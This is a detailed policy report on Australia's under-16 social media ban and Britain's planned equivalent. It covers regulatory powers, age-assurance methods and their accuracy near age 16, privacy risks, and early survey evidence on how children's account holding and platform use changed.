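At the end of March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It gives priority to platforms with many young users and features associated with harm. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said eSafety was moving into an "enforcement stance", according to *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. She said this would take time because eSafety needs evidence that a company failed to put appropriate systems in place. eSafety hoped to decide on action in at least some cases by mid-year.

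By then ministers had concluded that the regulator, eSafety, lacked the powers it needed. In June, Albanese and Wells announced in *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* that they would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety compel platforms to hand over evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* that this evidence could include board minutes and internal emails. The new powers would also cover app stores and the firms that carry out age checks, which could help eSafety test what the platforms had told it. These powers may matter more than the bigger fine, because a case about reasonable steps depends largely on what a company knew and chose not to do, and the company holds most of that evidence.

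Pinsent Masons' *Australian government looks to double down on enforcement* reports that senators sent the bill to an inquiry, with some concerned that the ban had not had enough time to work. The committee backed the bill on 25 August, comparing the new powers with those that Australia's competition and corporate regulators already have (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The Australian Human Rights Commission also supported it, but warned that the power to demand documents could extend to parents and children, and suggested clear limits in the law. X objected that eSafety could demand material about a service that only "may be" age-restricted. That objection has some force, but the problem follows from self-assessment, because eSafety often can't tell whether the duty covers a service until it has seen how the service works.

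The changes became law within the next eight weeks. By 20 October the maximum fine was A$109.2 million (about US$76 million), and eSafety could demand internal documents and question current or former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg. This is more than the A$99 million ministers had announced, probably because Australian law sets fines in "penalty units" whose dollar value rises over time. The original maximum was 150,000 units, or A$49.5 million at A$330 each. Twice as many units at A$364 each would give exactly A$109.2 million.

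Wells said in October that she expected all five services to end up in the Federal Court and that Inman Grant was using the new powers to prepare the case. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the regulator had not filed one by 20 October, so the investigations had produced no court penalty more than ten months after the ban began. The platforms say they are complying. Meta complains that companies remove teenagers inconsistently, and wants phone operating systems or app stores to supply one reliable age signal to everyone.

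Even the larger fine is small for these companies. Meta took in about US$200 billion in 2025, so US$76 million is less than four hours of its revenue. The maximum fine under the Digital Duty of Care is much higher, at 5% of global revenue, which for Meta would be around US$10 billion. The government had proposed A$109 million there too, but the Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, got this raised, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). It is unclear whether the higher maximum also applies to breaches of the age limit.

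According to Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, the same law also aims to give Australians a right to sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Previously, people who thought a platform had harmed them mostly had to rely on the regulator to act. Platforms will also have to let users switch off recommendation algorithms. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the duty of care if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election.

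### The British regulations

In September 2026, the British government still said it planned to use Australia's model, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). The regulations it laid before Parliament on 8 December are much stricter as written, but both Houses still have to approve them. EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) explains that the power to make them comes from section 214A, which Parliament added to the Online Safety Act 2023 this year.

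A service meets the British test if it has an infinite feed, or if it combines persuasive features with interaction between users. The regulations exempt services whose primary function is messaging, email, calls, online gaming, education, health, audio streaming or online shopping.

Covered platforms must use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has identified photo identity matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation as methods that can establish whether someone is at least 16. This should be easier to enforce than the Australian duty, because Ofcom can start by checking whether a platform uses one of these methods properly, while eSafety has to weigh everything a company does. However, facial age estimation is less accurate for people close to 16. Ofcom accepts that no system can stop all circumvention and plans to publish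 research on circumvention within a year of the start date.

Many adults will not have to do anything to prove their age. A platform can accept that they are old enough if their account has been open for more than 16 years, has a credit card attached or uses an email address that has passed an age check elsewhere.

Unlike eSafety, Ofcom has a formal role in deciding which services the ban covers. Large services must refer themselves to Ofcom by 29 April 2027, and it is due to publish its list of covered services by 7 May. The ban starts on 26 May, which could leave only 19 days to build an age check, so platforms that expect to be listed will have to start long before the list appears. Smaller services will presumably still have to work out for themselves whether they are covered.

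Companies that break the rules face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meta's maximum fine could approach US$20 billion, more than 200 times the Australian maximum for the same kind of failure. Regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum, but companies will still consider the difference when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

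### Four test cases

The two definitions give different results for YouTube, Discord, Pinterest and WhatsApp. The Australian column shows eSafety's published view of each service, and the British column shows what ministers expect, since Ofcom's list does not exist yet.

| Service | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | In | In |
| Discord | Out | In |
| Pinterest | Out | In |
| WhatsApp | Out | Out |

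YouTube falls under both bans, although a child who only watches videos barely interacts with anyone. Children who keep watching without an account may be worse off, because they lose the parental controls on a supervised account. The Australian ban doesn't cover the separate YouTube Kids app. British ministers have said they don't want to cut off learning and have encouraged platforms to build children's spaces that prioritize safe, educational material.

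**Pinterest** lets people collect images on boards. eSafety decided that social interaction was not a significant purpose of the service, so it fails the first Australian condition. The March 2026 rule did not bring Pinterest under the ban, despite its endless, personalised feed, because a service must also meet the older conditions. In Britain, a feed of other people's content is enough for a service to be covered. The British result makes more sense if the worry is endless scrolling, but leaving Pinterest out seems right if the worry is strangers, bullying and pressure from friends.

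**Discord** hosts group chats that range from a few friends playing a game to public communities with many thousands of members. eSafety decided that the ban does not cover it. In December the British government named it as in scope for the first time, so ministers presumably do not regard messaging as its primary function. Either reading is defensible, because a private server for five classmates works much like WhatsApp and a large public one works more like Reddit.

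**WhatsApp** is exempt from both bans as a messaging service, even though it also has disappearing status updates and public channels. The exemption protects family chats, which few people want to ban. It also means that if a group of 13-year-olds moves its bullying from Instagram comments to a class group chat, neither age limit applies. Britain plans to address part of this gap by regulating functions on any service that offers them, including games. Further regulations, due by May 2027, would restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s unless the company can satisfy the government that it manages the risk. They would do little about bullying by classmates.

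Australia and Britain started with different definitions of social media, and each ended up borrowing from the other. Australia defined it by a service's purpose, which requires a judgement about why people use the service, and later added a list of features. Britain defined it by a service's features, which are easier to observe, but infinite feeds also appear on shopping sites and music apps, so it had to exempt some services based on their purpose. I expect other countries to have the same problem, because a teenager can do most of the things that worry parents on services that few people would call social media.

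California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised with their data unless a parent consents. The state adopted a further law on addictive social media in September 2026. Under the 2024 act, a 14-year-old without parental consent could keep a YouTube or Pinterest account but would get less personalised recommendations. Discord and WhatsApp would change much less, because messages from friends are not recommendations. This approach avoids judging whether a whole service is good or bad for children, but it does not address messages from strangers.

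Canada's Bill C-34 would let a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, exempt platforms with adequate safeguards. YouTube might therefore regain its younger users by improving its protections, an option it doesn't have in Australia. The Commission would have to judge each application, and would probably face the same difficulty as eSafety, because the companies know far more than any regulator about how their products affect children.

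## How platforms check a user's age

The Australian and British rules largely let platforms choose how they check ages, and most companies combine several methods. Each method uses different evidence and is prone to different errors.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared birthdate | A date that the user types | An exact age | The user lies |
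| Age inference | Contacts, posts and account history | A likelihood that the user is under 16 | New accounts have no history |
| App store signal | The birthdate on the phone's account | An age range | Nobody checked that birthdate |
| Facial age estimation | A live selfie | An estimated age, or a yes or no | It errs by years near the limit |
| Identity document | A photo of the document and a live selfie | A date of birth | Some teenagers have no document |
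| Bank or email check | A bank login, a card or an email address | Confirmation from existing records | Few records cover 16-year-olds |
| Reusable proof | One earlier check, saved on the phone | "Over 16" and nothing else | Somebody else uses the phone |

All seven checks apply only to users the platform believes are in a country that requires them, so a teenager using a VPN may never face one.

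### Birthdates, behaviour and phone settings

Asking users to type in a birthdate is free and reveals little about them, but a false date keeps working for years. eSafety gives the example of a child who joins at 12 and claims to be 14. Two years later the platform's records show a 16-year-old, although the child is only 14. Almost all false ages are too high, because many children add years to their age online and very few subtract them. A declared age of 17 is therefore weak evidence that a user is that old, while a declared age of 14 is quite strong evidence that a user is no older.

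Age inference usually starts from the declared age and looks for signs that it is false, such as friends who are mostly 13 or birthday messages that mention an age. Wiggin, a British law firm, reports that Ofcom has warned about platforms that rely on this approach without actively checking users' ages. The method has a gap at sign-up, when the software has no behaviour to analyse. In Australia, some models appeared to take months to flag a likely under-16 with high confidence. Inference works better for confirming that a user is an adult, since a child can't easily fake ten years of account history.

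Platforms can also get age information from phones and app stores. Apple's Age Range API, for example, lets an app request the age range attached to the device. eSafety considers using it good practice and has criticised platforms that did not, some of which had argued for years that app stores should do more of the checking. Ofcom's list of methods that work at an age limit of 16 does not include these signals. Baker (2026), of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, questioned the omission because people who have already proved their age to Apple, Google or Microsoft will have to hand over more data. That is a fair point if the company checked the user's age, but sometimes a parent or child only typed in a date while setting up the phone. The signal is then another self-declared birthdate, though a child may find it harder to change.

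### Documents, banks and email addresses

In photo ID matching, the user uploads a passport or driving licence and takes a live photo, and software compares the two faces. The live photo makes it hard for a 14-year-old to use an older sister's passport unless the sister helps. This method is more reliable than any age estimate, but the user has to hand over a name, a face and a document number just to prove their age.

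Banks have usually already checked their customers' ages. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, described two ways to use those checks (ICO, 2024). With open banking, the user completes the check by logging in to their own banking app. A platform can also check a debit card, but British children can open a bank account from the age of 11, so having a card doesn't show that someone is 16. The platform needs the age on the bank's records.

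Other records are useful for checking whether someone is 18, but not whether they are 16. A credit card shows that its holder is an adult, and an email address can do the same if other companies' records link it to an adult. Either can show that a 40-year-old is old enough for social media, but they can't distinguish a 16-year-old from a 15-year-old, because neither teenager has a credit card or many records with other companies. In a letter to the government in June, Griffiths (2026), writing for Ofcom, said checks at 16 were technically feasible but fewer methods were available than at 18.

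Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed in October. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that the assessment left out credit cards, mobile network checks and email checks, and judged parental consent ineffective. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds in Britain have a photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100,000 16- and 17-year-olds have no passport or driving licence. They are old enough to hold an account but could lose access at first, because they may need a document if another check fails.

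### How accurate face scans are near 16

Facial age estimation predicts a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. Developers train a model on faces of known age, and the model bases its prediction on features such as skin texture and bone structure. The platform compares the predicted age with a threshold, and the provider should then delete the image. A scan typically takes 40 seconds or less. A few companies estimate age from voices or hand movements instead, but those methods are less mature.

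Some of the most detailed measurements near 16 come from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the volume on age estimation from a trial that the Australian government funded before the ban. The testers scanned school students and adult volunteers whose real ages they knew. These are the combined results of six providers when the software had to decide whether a person was at least 16:

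| Real age | Number of tests | Share passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 99% |

The scan passed 15-year-olds almost as often as 16-year-olds. If equal numbers of each took it, 46% of those who passed would be 15. The software also tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The average 15-year-old is about fifteen and a half, so software whose estimates were too high as often as too low would pass fewer than half of them.

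The figures probably overstate the industry's accuracy, because the testers left out two more providers whose results at this threshold were consistently poor. But a platform can buy a better-than-average product. The best systems in the trial missed a person's real age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, compared with about three years for 15-year-olds across the six providers. The trial also reports conflicting rates for wrongly rejected teenagers. The table gives 13.9% at age 16 and 8.7% at 17, but the accompanying text gives 8.5% and 2.6%.

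Despite these results, the Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that age estimation can work in Australia if platforms add a buffer. A platform with a limit of 16 might accept only people the software estimates to be 19 or older, reject those who look far too young and send everyone in between to another check. The scheme found that wrong passes approach zero only when the estimated age reaches 19 or 20. It says that anyone who expects a face scan to enforce an exact age without a buffer or a margin of error misunderstands the technology.

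This is reasonable, but it means that many 16-year-olds will have to prove their age in some other way. The scheme's description also seems optimistic. It puts the uncertain zone at two or three years on either side of the limit and treats errors beyond it as negligible, but a quarter of children under 13 passed as 16.

Results from other tests vary widely. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in 2025 that Yoti, a large British provider, had measured its own average error for ages 13 to 17 at 1.1 years. The site also reported that in tests a year earlier by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, average errors in the child online safety category ranged from 2.5 years for Yoti to 5.2 years for the least accurate system. Yoti's software may well have improved in between, but independent figures deserve more weight because vendors choose their own test photos.

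Accuracy also depends on who is being scanned. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that, near the age limits, some systems were less accurate for women and girls and for people who are not white. It also found more wrong passes among people with darker skin, and too few Indigenous Australians in companies' training data. *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, by the British science ministry (DSIT), found similar bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity. It traced the bias to gaps in the data, which are hard to fill because collecting images of children's faces raises ethical and legal problems.

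The trial's final report nevertheless claimed "no significant evidence" of systematic differences in error rates between skin tone groups. But according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the Guardian analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Both findings could be true, because skin tone is a poor stand-in for ethnicity, and an average over everyone with a medium skin tone can hide a large error for one ethnic group. An Indigenous 14-year-old may therefore be more likely to get past the ban, and an Indigenous 17-year-old may be more likely to lose an account they are entitled to.

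### The waterfall

Since every cheap check is unreliable near 16 and every reliable one is intrusive, eSafety's waterfall starts with the cheap ones. In practice it might work like this:

1. A new user types a birthdate, and the platform compares it with the age range from the phone.
2. If they conflict, or if age inference later suggests a younger user, the platform asks for a face scan.
3. If the estimate is comfortably above 16, the user keeps the account.
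4. If the estimate falls in the buffer, the platform asks for a bank check or an identity document.

Most adults would need only the first step, and only people whose age remained in doubt would have to show a document. But the design depends on what triggers each step. A 14-year-old who claims to be 17 and gives the platform no reason to doubt it will never reach the stronger checks.

The number of underage users who get through also depends on how the platform combines its checks. Suppose two independent checks would each wrongly pass 20% of 15-year-olds. If a child must pass both, 4% get through. If passing either one is enough, 36% do. A platform that lets everyone who fails the first check try a second, no stronger one therefore blocks fewer children than a single check would.

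Repeating the same check can be worse still. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing a strictly set face scan on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of passing at least once in *n* tries would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 67% after five tries and 89% after ten. The 20% figure is illustrative and far below the 73% in the Australian trial.

Repeated scans of one face are not independent, because the face stays the same even when the light, angle and expression change. If a fifth of 15-year-olds always looked 16 to the software and the rest never did, 20% would pass whether they tried once or ten times. The true pass rate after ten tries lies somewhere between 20% and the 89% given by the formula, which assumes independent scans. Most of the increase from repeated tries would come from children whose estimated age is already close to the threshold.

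### Where the checks broke down in Australia

In March 2026, three months into the ban, eSafety published four observations about how the platforms' checks had gone wrong.

The first was about messages to users who had already said they were under 16. Before the ban began, at least one platform told these users that they could take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. The platform reportedly wanted to avoid blocking people who had made a genuine mistake, but eSafety thought it obvious that many children would try the check. Hardly anyone pretends to be younger, so the platform already had good evidence of these users' ages. It let a face scan override that evidence, even though face scans are least accurate for 14- and 15-year-olds. In its guidance, eSafety had told platforms to stop users from raising their declared age to keep an account.

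The second was about repeated attempts. Providers of the technology generally recommend no more than five attempts, to allow for technical problems, but some platforms allowed ten or more. Others offered the same kind of check again each time someone flagged an account. Some platforms capped the number of attempts after talking to eSafety.

The third weak point was how platforms handled reports from parents and others. On some platforms, people without an account had difficulty reporting a child, or the form covered only children under 13. Some companies had moderators look through a reported account for signs of the child's age. If they found none, the child kept the account without an age check. Better systems respond to a report by running an age check, which also protects adults from losing their accounts to malicious reports.

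The fourth observation, the most basic and probably the most important, was that some platforms had not done enough to stop under-16s from opening accounts. Most did not check age at sign-up or soon after, so a 13-year-old could open an account by entering a false birthdate. Some did not use age inference to enforce the ban, even where they already had a working model. A child who was refused after entering a true birthdate could sometimes try again the next day with a false one, because the block lasted only hours. Consistent with this, most parents whose children kept their accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

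These failures had little to do with the limits of the technology. A face scan that wrongly passes many 15-year-olds is a technical problem, but never asking for a scan is the platform's choice, and that difference will matter if eSafety takes a company to court.

### What the checks cost adults

Some platforms in Australia that did not trust their age inference logged out every user there and required an age check before anyone could return. This closes many of the gaps, but it makes every adult user take a check meant to find children.

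Britain already has some experience of checking adults' ages on a large scale, because the Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from pornography and other harmful material. *Online Safety*, a summary of Ofcom's research by the law firm RPC, reports 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, a 23-fold increase. If each check took 40 seconds, which is typical of a face scan, the total would be about 770,000 hours, though little time for any one person.

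In the Australian trial, the software wrongly rejected 1.4% of people aged 21 and over as under 16. At that rate, a platform with 10 million adult users would send about 140,000 of them to a second check, and a larger buffer would increase that number. Adults without a current document or an online bank account could have trouble getting back in.

Age checks can also reduce companies' revenue. Ofcom found that traffic had fallen significantly at many pornography services, which cut revenue for those that relied on advertising. Some visitors presumably stopped using such sites, and others went to sites that didn't check. Social media companies also rely on advertising, so they have a commercial reason to check as few users as possible. British ministers expect the exemptions for long-standing accounts and linked credit cards to spare many adults a check, but Ofcom has said that "many" will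 still need one.

### Privacy and data breaches

Age checks can create collections of face images and identity documents that attract thieves. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a system belonging to one of its customer service contractors and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A year earlier, the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an identity verification company whose clients included TikTok and X, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year.

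The Discord case shows a risk of the waterfall, since the people most at risk were those who had disputed a decision about their age and had to send stronger proof. A platform may scan faces on the user's phone and delete every image, yet still accumulate copies of passports through its appeals process. Stronger checks therefore need stricter deletion rules than weaker ones, and those rules should also cover contractors and customer service staff.

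The Australian trial found that most providers of facial age estimation did not keep facial images, and that two ran the estimate entirely on the user's device. But according to Biometric Update, some companies in the wider trial were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, which could lead to unnecessary collection and retention of data.

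On 8 December 2026 the ICO published its findings from voluntary reviews, conducted between February and July, of 14 companies that carry out age checks. KBY Technologies' *ICO Age Check Review* reports that 13 of the 14 had measures to collect only the data they needed and to keep it no longer than necessary. In some cases the website received only a confirmation that the user met the age limit, not the document or photo. The ICO made 167 recommendations. The companies accepted all of them at least in part and had carried out more than 84%.

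Most of the problems the ICO found were ones users can't see. It was often unclear whether the website, the age-check company or a third party was responsible, which makes it hard to know whom to complain to. Some companies reused data from age checks to develop their own products, and the ICO questioned how much choice people had about this. It told nine of the 14 companies to explain their practices more clearly, partly because their privacy information was not suitable for children. It also warned companies to test their systems for bias before using them.

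The result is encouraging, but the sample was not representative. The companies volunteered, and the review left out those that already held certificates under an industry scheme. It also covered only the companies that run the checks, not the platforms that buy them.

The same regulator is pressing platforms to check more people. The ICO wrote to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X in March, urging them to strengthen their age checks, and reported in May that some were taking or considering further steps (ICO, 2026). Data protection law supports both stronger checks and limits on the data they collect. A company that lets an 11-year-old open an account is collecting a child's data illegally, and if it also keeps the child's passport photo, it is collecting too much.

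### Proving an age without revealing an identity

A reusable proof of age could meet both demands better than the current methods. The user proves their age once, to a bank, a government or a specialist company, and then shows websites only a confirmation. *Part A*, the main report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, praises Yoti for offering reusable tokens, digital confirmations that a person can present to more than one service. Ofcom's list includes digital identity services that work in a similar way.

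The European Commission published a blueprint for an age-checking app in July 2025. Once a user has proved their age with an identity document or another trusted source, the app receives a batch of single-use proofs. Each proof shows a website that the person is above the age limit without revealing their name or birthdate. The organisation that issued the proof should not learn which site the person visited. Because each proof works only once, two websites can't compare proofs to find out that they share a visitor. The first version was for proving that someone is over 18, but governments can adapt it to other ages.

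The proof shows that somebody passed a check, but that person may not be the one now holding the phone. A 17-year-old could lend a phone to a younger brother for the minute it takes to open an account. The platform could make lending less convenient by asking for a new proof from time to time, or by requiring a fingerprint or face unlock before the app releases one.

Someone also has to issue the first proof of age from a reliable record. The Age Check Certification Scheme considers face estimates unsuitable for this, because a guess that someone is probably over 16 is too uncertain for a lasting credential. The app would therefore not help a 16-year-old without a passport, driving licence or bank account until they got one of these.

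## What changed in Australia after the ban

In January 2026 the Australian regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said she was "very pleased with these preliminary results". The first results of eSafety's evaluation of the ban, published at the end of July, showed that more than four in five children aged 10 to 15 were still using at least one of those platforms.

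Both findings can be true because children can keep using a platform after it closes their account. They may have another account, and anyone can watch YouTube without logging in. The ban's effect looks large when measured by accounts removed, modest when measured by children who hold an account, and small when measured by children who use the platforms.

### Accounts removed

The platforms reported the 4.7 million figure in response to legal notices from eSafety. eSafety pointed out that the figure covers accounts, not people, and that some of those accounts had been idle before the ban. A 14-year-old with accounts on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube would count four times. The research protocol *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* estimated that the ban would affect about 1,194,000 young people, which works out to roughly four closed accounts per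 person.

By early March the platforms had blocked more than 300,000 further accounts, including some that children had tried to open but couldn't.

In the ban's first year, Meta barred access to 1,536,000 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That is more than the estimated number of young people affected, even though it covers only two of the ten platforms. Meta had removed more than 500,000 accounts by the time the law took effect, but only a little over 750,000 by 30 June (Meta, 2026). Meta removed about as many accounts in the five months after June as in the seven months before.

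Australian children are unlikely to have opened three-quarters of a million new accounts in those five months. Meta says it had improved its age inference and strengthened its blocks on people who sign up again. Some of the increase may also come from the same children losing a second or third account. The total can rise because enforcement has improved or because the sign-up process lets too many children in. A platform that stopped every under-16 from joining would soon have almost nothing to remove. These totals also cannot be used to work out how many underage accounts remain.

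### Children with accounts

In November and December 2025, eSafety recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, for a study with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It plans to follow the families for two years. In March and April 2026, about three months into the ban, it followed up with 1,021 of the children to find out how many still had accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) analyses the 803 who were still under 16.

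The share of these children with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used at least one of the platforms in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The results for the five most popular platforms were:

| Platform | Had an account, 2025 | Had an account, 2026 | Used it, 2025 | Used it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
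| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The headline figure of 81.5% mostly reflects YouTube, which nearly three-quarters of the children used, many without an account. No other platform reached more than about a third of them, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five Australian children under 16 are on Instagram or TikTok. The data also don't show that the ban took many children off those apps. The number with a TikTok account fell by almost a quarter, but the number using TikTok hardly changed. The falls in the number with Instagram and Facebook accounts were too small to distinguish from chance.

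Because the same children answered both times, eSafety could also follow individuals. Of every 100 children, 37 had an account before the ban and still had one three months later. Another 13 had lost all their accounts, but 10 of those were still using the platforms, presumably logged out or through somebody else's account, and only 3 no longer used any of them. Another 5 had no account before the ban but had since gained one.

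The evaluation has no comparison group of children unaffected by the ban. The children were also about four months older at the second survey, and children tend to open accounts as they get older. Without the ban, the share with an account might have risen slightly from 52.4%, so the ban could have reduced account-holding by somewhat more than 10 percentage points.

### Why children still had accounts

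Of the 357 children who still had an account, half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Others said that their account listed an age of 16 or above (37.1%) or that an age check had got their age wrong (18.2%). Children could choose more than one answer. Fewer used tricks such as make-up or somebody else's ID (12.0%), got help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing one (8.5%) or used a VPN (7.4%).

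The answers are consistent with the faults that eSafety had already found in the platforms' age checks. Few children needed a VPN or a borrowed passport to stay on the platforms, because few had faced much of an obstacle. Regulators therefore cannot use the low circumvention figures to estimate how many children would try harder if platforms checked everybody.

An earlier survey found a larger drop. In January and February, eSafety asked 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds whether their child had an account on any of the ten platforms. Parents reported that the share with an account fell from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3%, a drop of 18 points. In the later survey, the children's own answers showed a drop of 10 points. The two surveys covered different ages, and the parents had to remember whether their child had an account before December. Some parents probably also did not know that their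 child still had an account or had opened another.

The evaluation gives some support to that explanation. Among parents whose children said they had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months later, and the share who were sure of it fell from 67.6% to 52.2%. The decline in awareness appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

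Critics of the ban had warned that children would hide their social media use, and one parent told eSafety that their child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs". But eSafety offers two other explanations. Parents may assume that the law has worked and stop asking, or they may have been unusually attentive in late 2025, when the ban was often in the news. In all three cases, a parent who thinks a daughter is off social media is less likely to notice if somebody there is harassing her.

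The parents' survey also showed that platforms accounted for only part of the decline. Among parents whose child had lost or given up at least one account, 43.6% said the platform had closed it, 36.3% said the child had and 26.6% said a parent had. These answers overlap, but they suggest that the law influenced some families directly, which a safety duty covering only app design might not have done.

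### How much teenagers use the platforms

The share of children in the evaluation who reported using social media daily was about three in five both before the ban and three months into it. In the second survey, children estimated that they spent an average of 2 hours and 9 minutes on social media on a school day and almost 4 hours on a weekend day. eSafety had not asked about hours in the first survey, so it is unclear whether time spent had fallen. According to its technical report on the follow-up, eSafety is also collecting data directly from some participants' phones, which should eventually show how reliable such estimates are.

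*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, tried to get around the lack of a comparison group by comparing teenagers just below 16 with teenagers just above it. The ban stops applying on a teenager's 16th birthday, while most other things about their life change gradually, so a sudden jump in social media use at that age could be attributed to the ban. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 from across Australia just before the ban, and 408 of them again about three months later. Two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales.

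The researchers found no clear jump in daily use at age 16, but the result is so imprecise that it is nearly useless as a test of the ban. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 to be included, because almost a third of the sample was aged 12 or 13. Barnes and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of 45 points and acknowledge that it was too small to detect smaller effects that would still matter. They also point out that many Australians get a learner's driving licence or can leave school at 16, which may change how they use social media regardless of the ban.

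The simpler figures in the study are more informative:

| Age at follow-up | Used social media daily, before | Used social media daily, after |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% |

The 14- and 15-year-olds also reported spending about 15 minutes less a day on social media. If the older teenagers show what would have happened without the ban, the ban cut daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds by about 18 points, a substantial effect. But there were only about 100 older teenagers, and their habits may have been changing for other reasons, such as starting the last years of school. The sample was also not representative. The researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements and needed a parent's consent, so families with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to join.

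The most recent survey data come from July 2026, seven months into the ban. Researchers at James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 for a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Of these teenagers, 57 had lost an account and 60 had received an age check from at least one platform, but 105 (77%) had kept or created at least one account. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 84%. This result is consistent with the compliance rate of about 27% that University of Chicago researchers found among 14- and 15-year-olds, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026).

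In the *JAMA Pediatrics* study, these teenagers' daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. This comparison is weaker than the account figures because the surveys were almost two and a half years apart. If use had been rising before the ban, a similar level in 2026 could hide a reduction, and if it had been falling, the ban might have had no effect. A modest change in either direction would also be hard to detect with 136 people.

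The surveys in all three studies also took place in March, April or July, before most of Meta's later removals. The company closed hundreds of thousands more accounts in the second half of the year, and a child who had never received an age check in March might have received one by October.

### Did children move to other services?

Some children moved to other services after the ban, at least to messaging apps. In the eSafety evaluation, the share of children who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. This is probably the easiest switch, since the ban exempts messaging services and friends can continue their group conversations there. One parent described a daughter who had exchanged phone numbers with friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group.

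Depending on age, between 20% and 54% of participants in the *BMJ* study said they had spent more time on messaging apps since the ban, while 3% to 13% said they had spent less. In the evaluation, the increase appeared only among girls, who were using social media just as often as before. Boys said they used social media less often, but their messaging did not increase significantly. The increase therefore does not seem to be a simple switch from social media to messaging.

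More messaging could reduce some harms and worsen others. A class group chat on WhatsApp has no algorithm choosing videos to keep a child watching, and it is harder for strangers to find. But bullying can move there too, out of sight of parents and teachers.

The evidence on online games is mixed. In the evaluation, the share of children who played daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%, and the average frequency rose significantly. In the *BMJ* study, about as many participants reported less gaming as more. Use of some smaller social platforms also grew. The share of children using Pinterest, which the ban does not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, although Reddit is one of the ten platforms supposed to keep under-16s out. In January, eSafety had found that downloads of alternative apps rose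 sharply when the ban began, but that use of them did not rise as much.

The ban may not explain all of these changes. Children's tastes in apps change quickly anyway, so Pinterest might have grown without it. The first survey also took place at the end of the Australian school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second during the following school year. In the second survey, the children reported doing more homework, which almost certainly has nothing to do with social media, and the time of year could also explain part of the increase in messaging.

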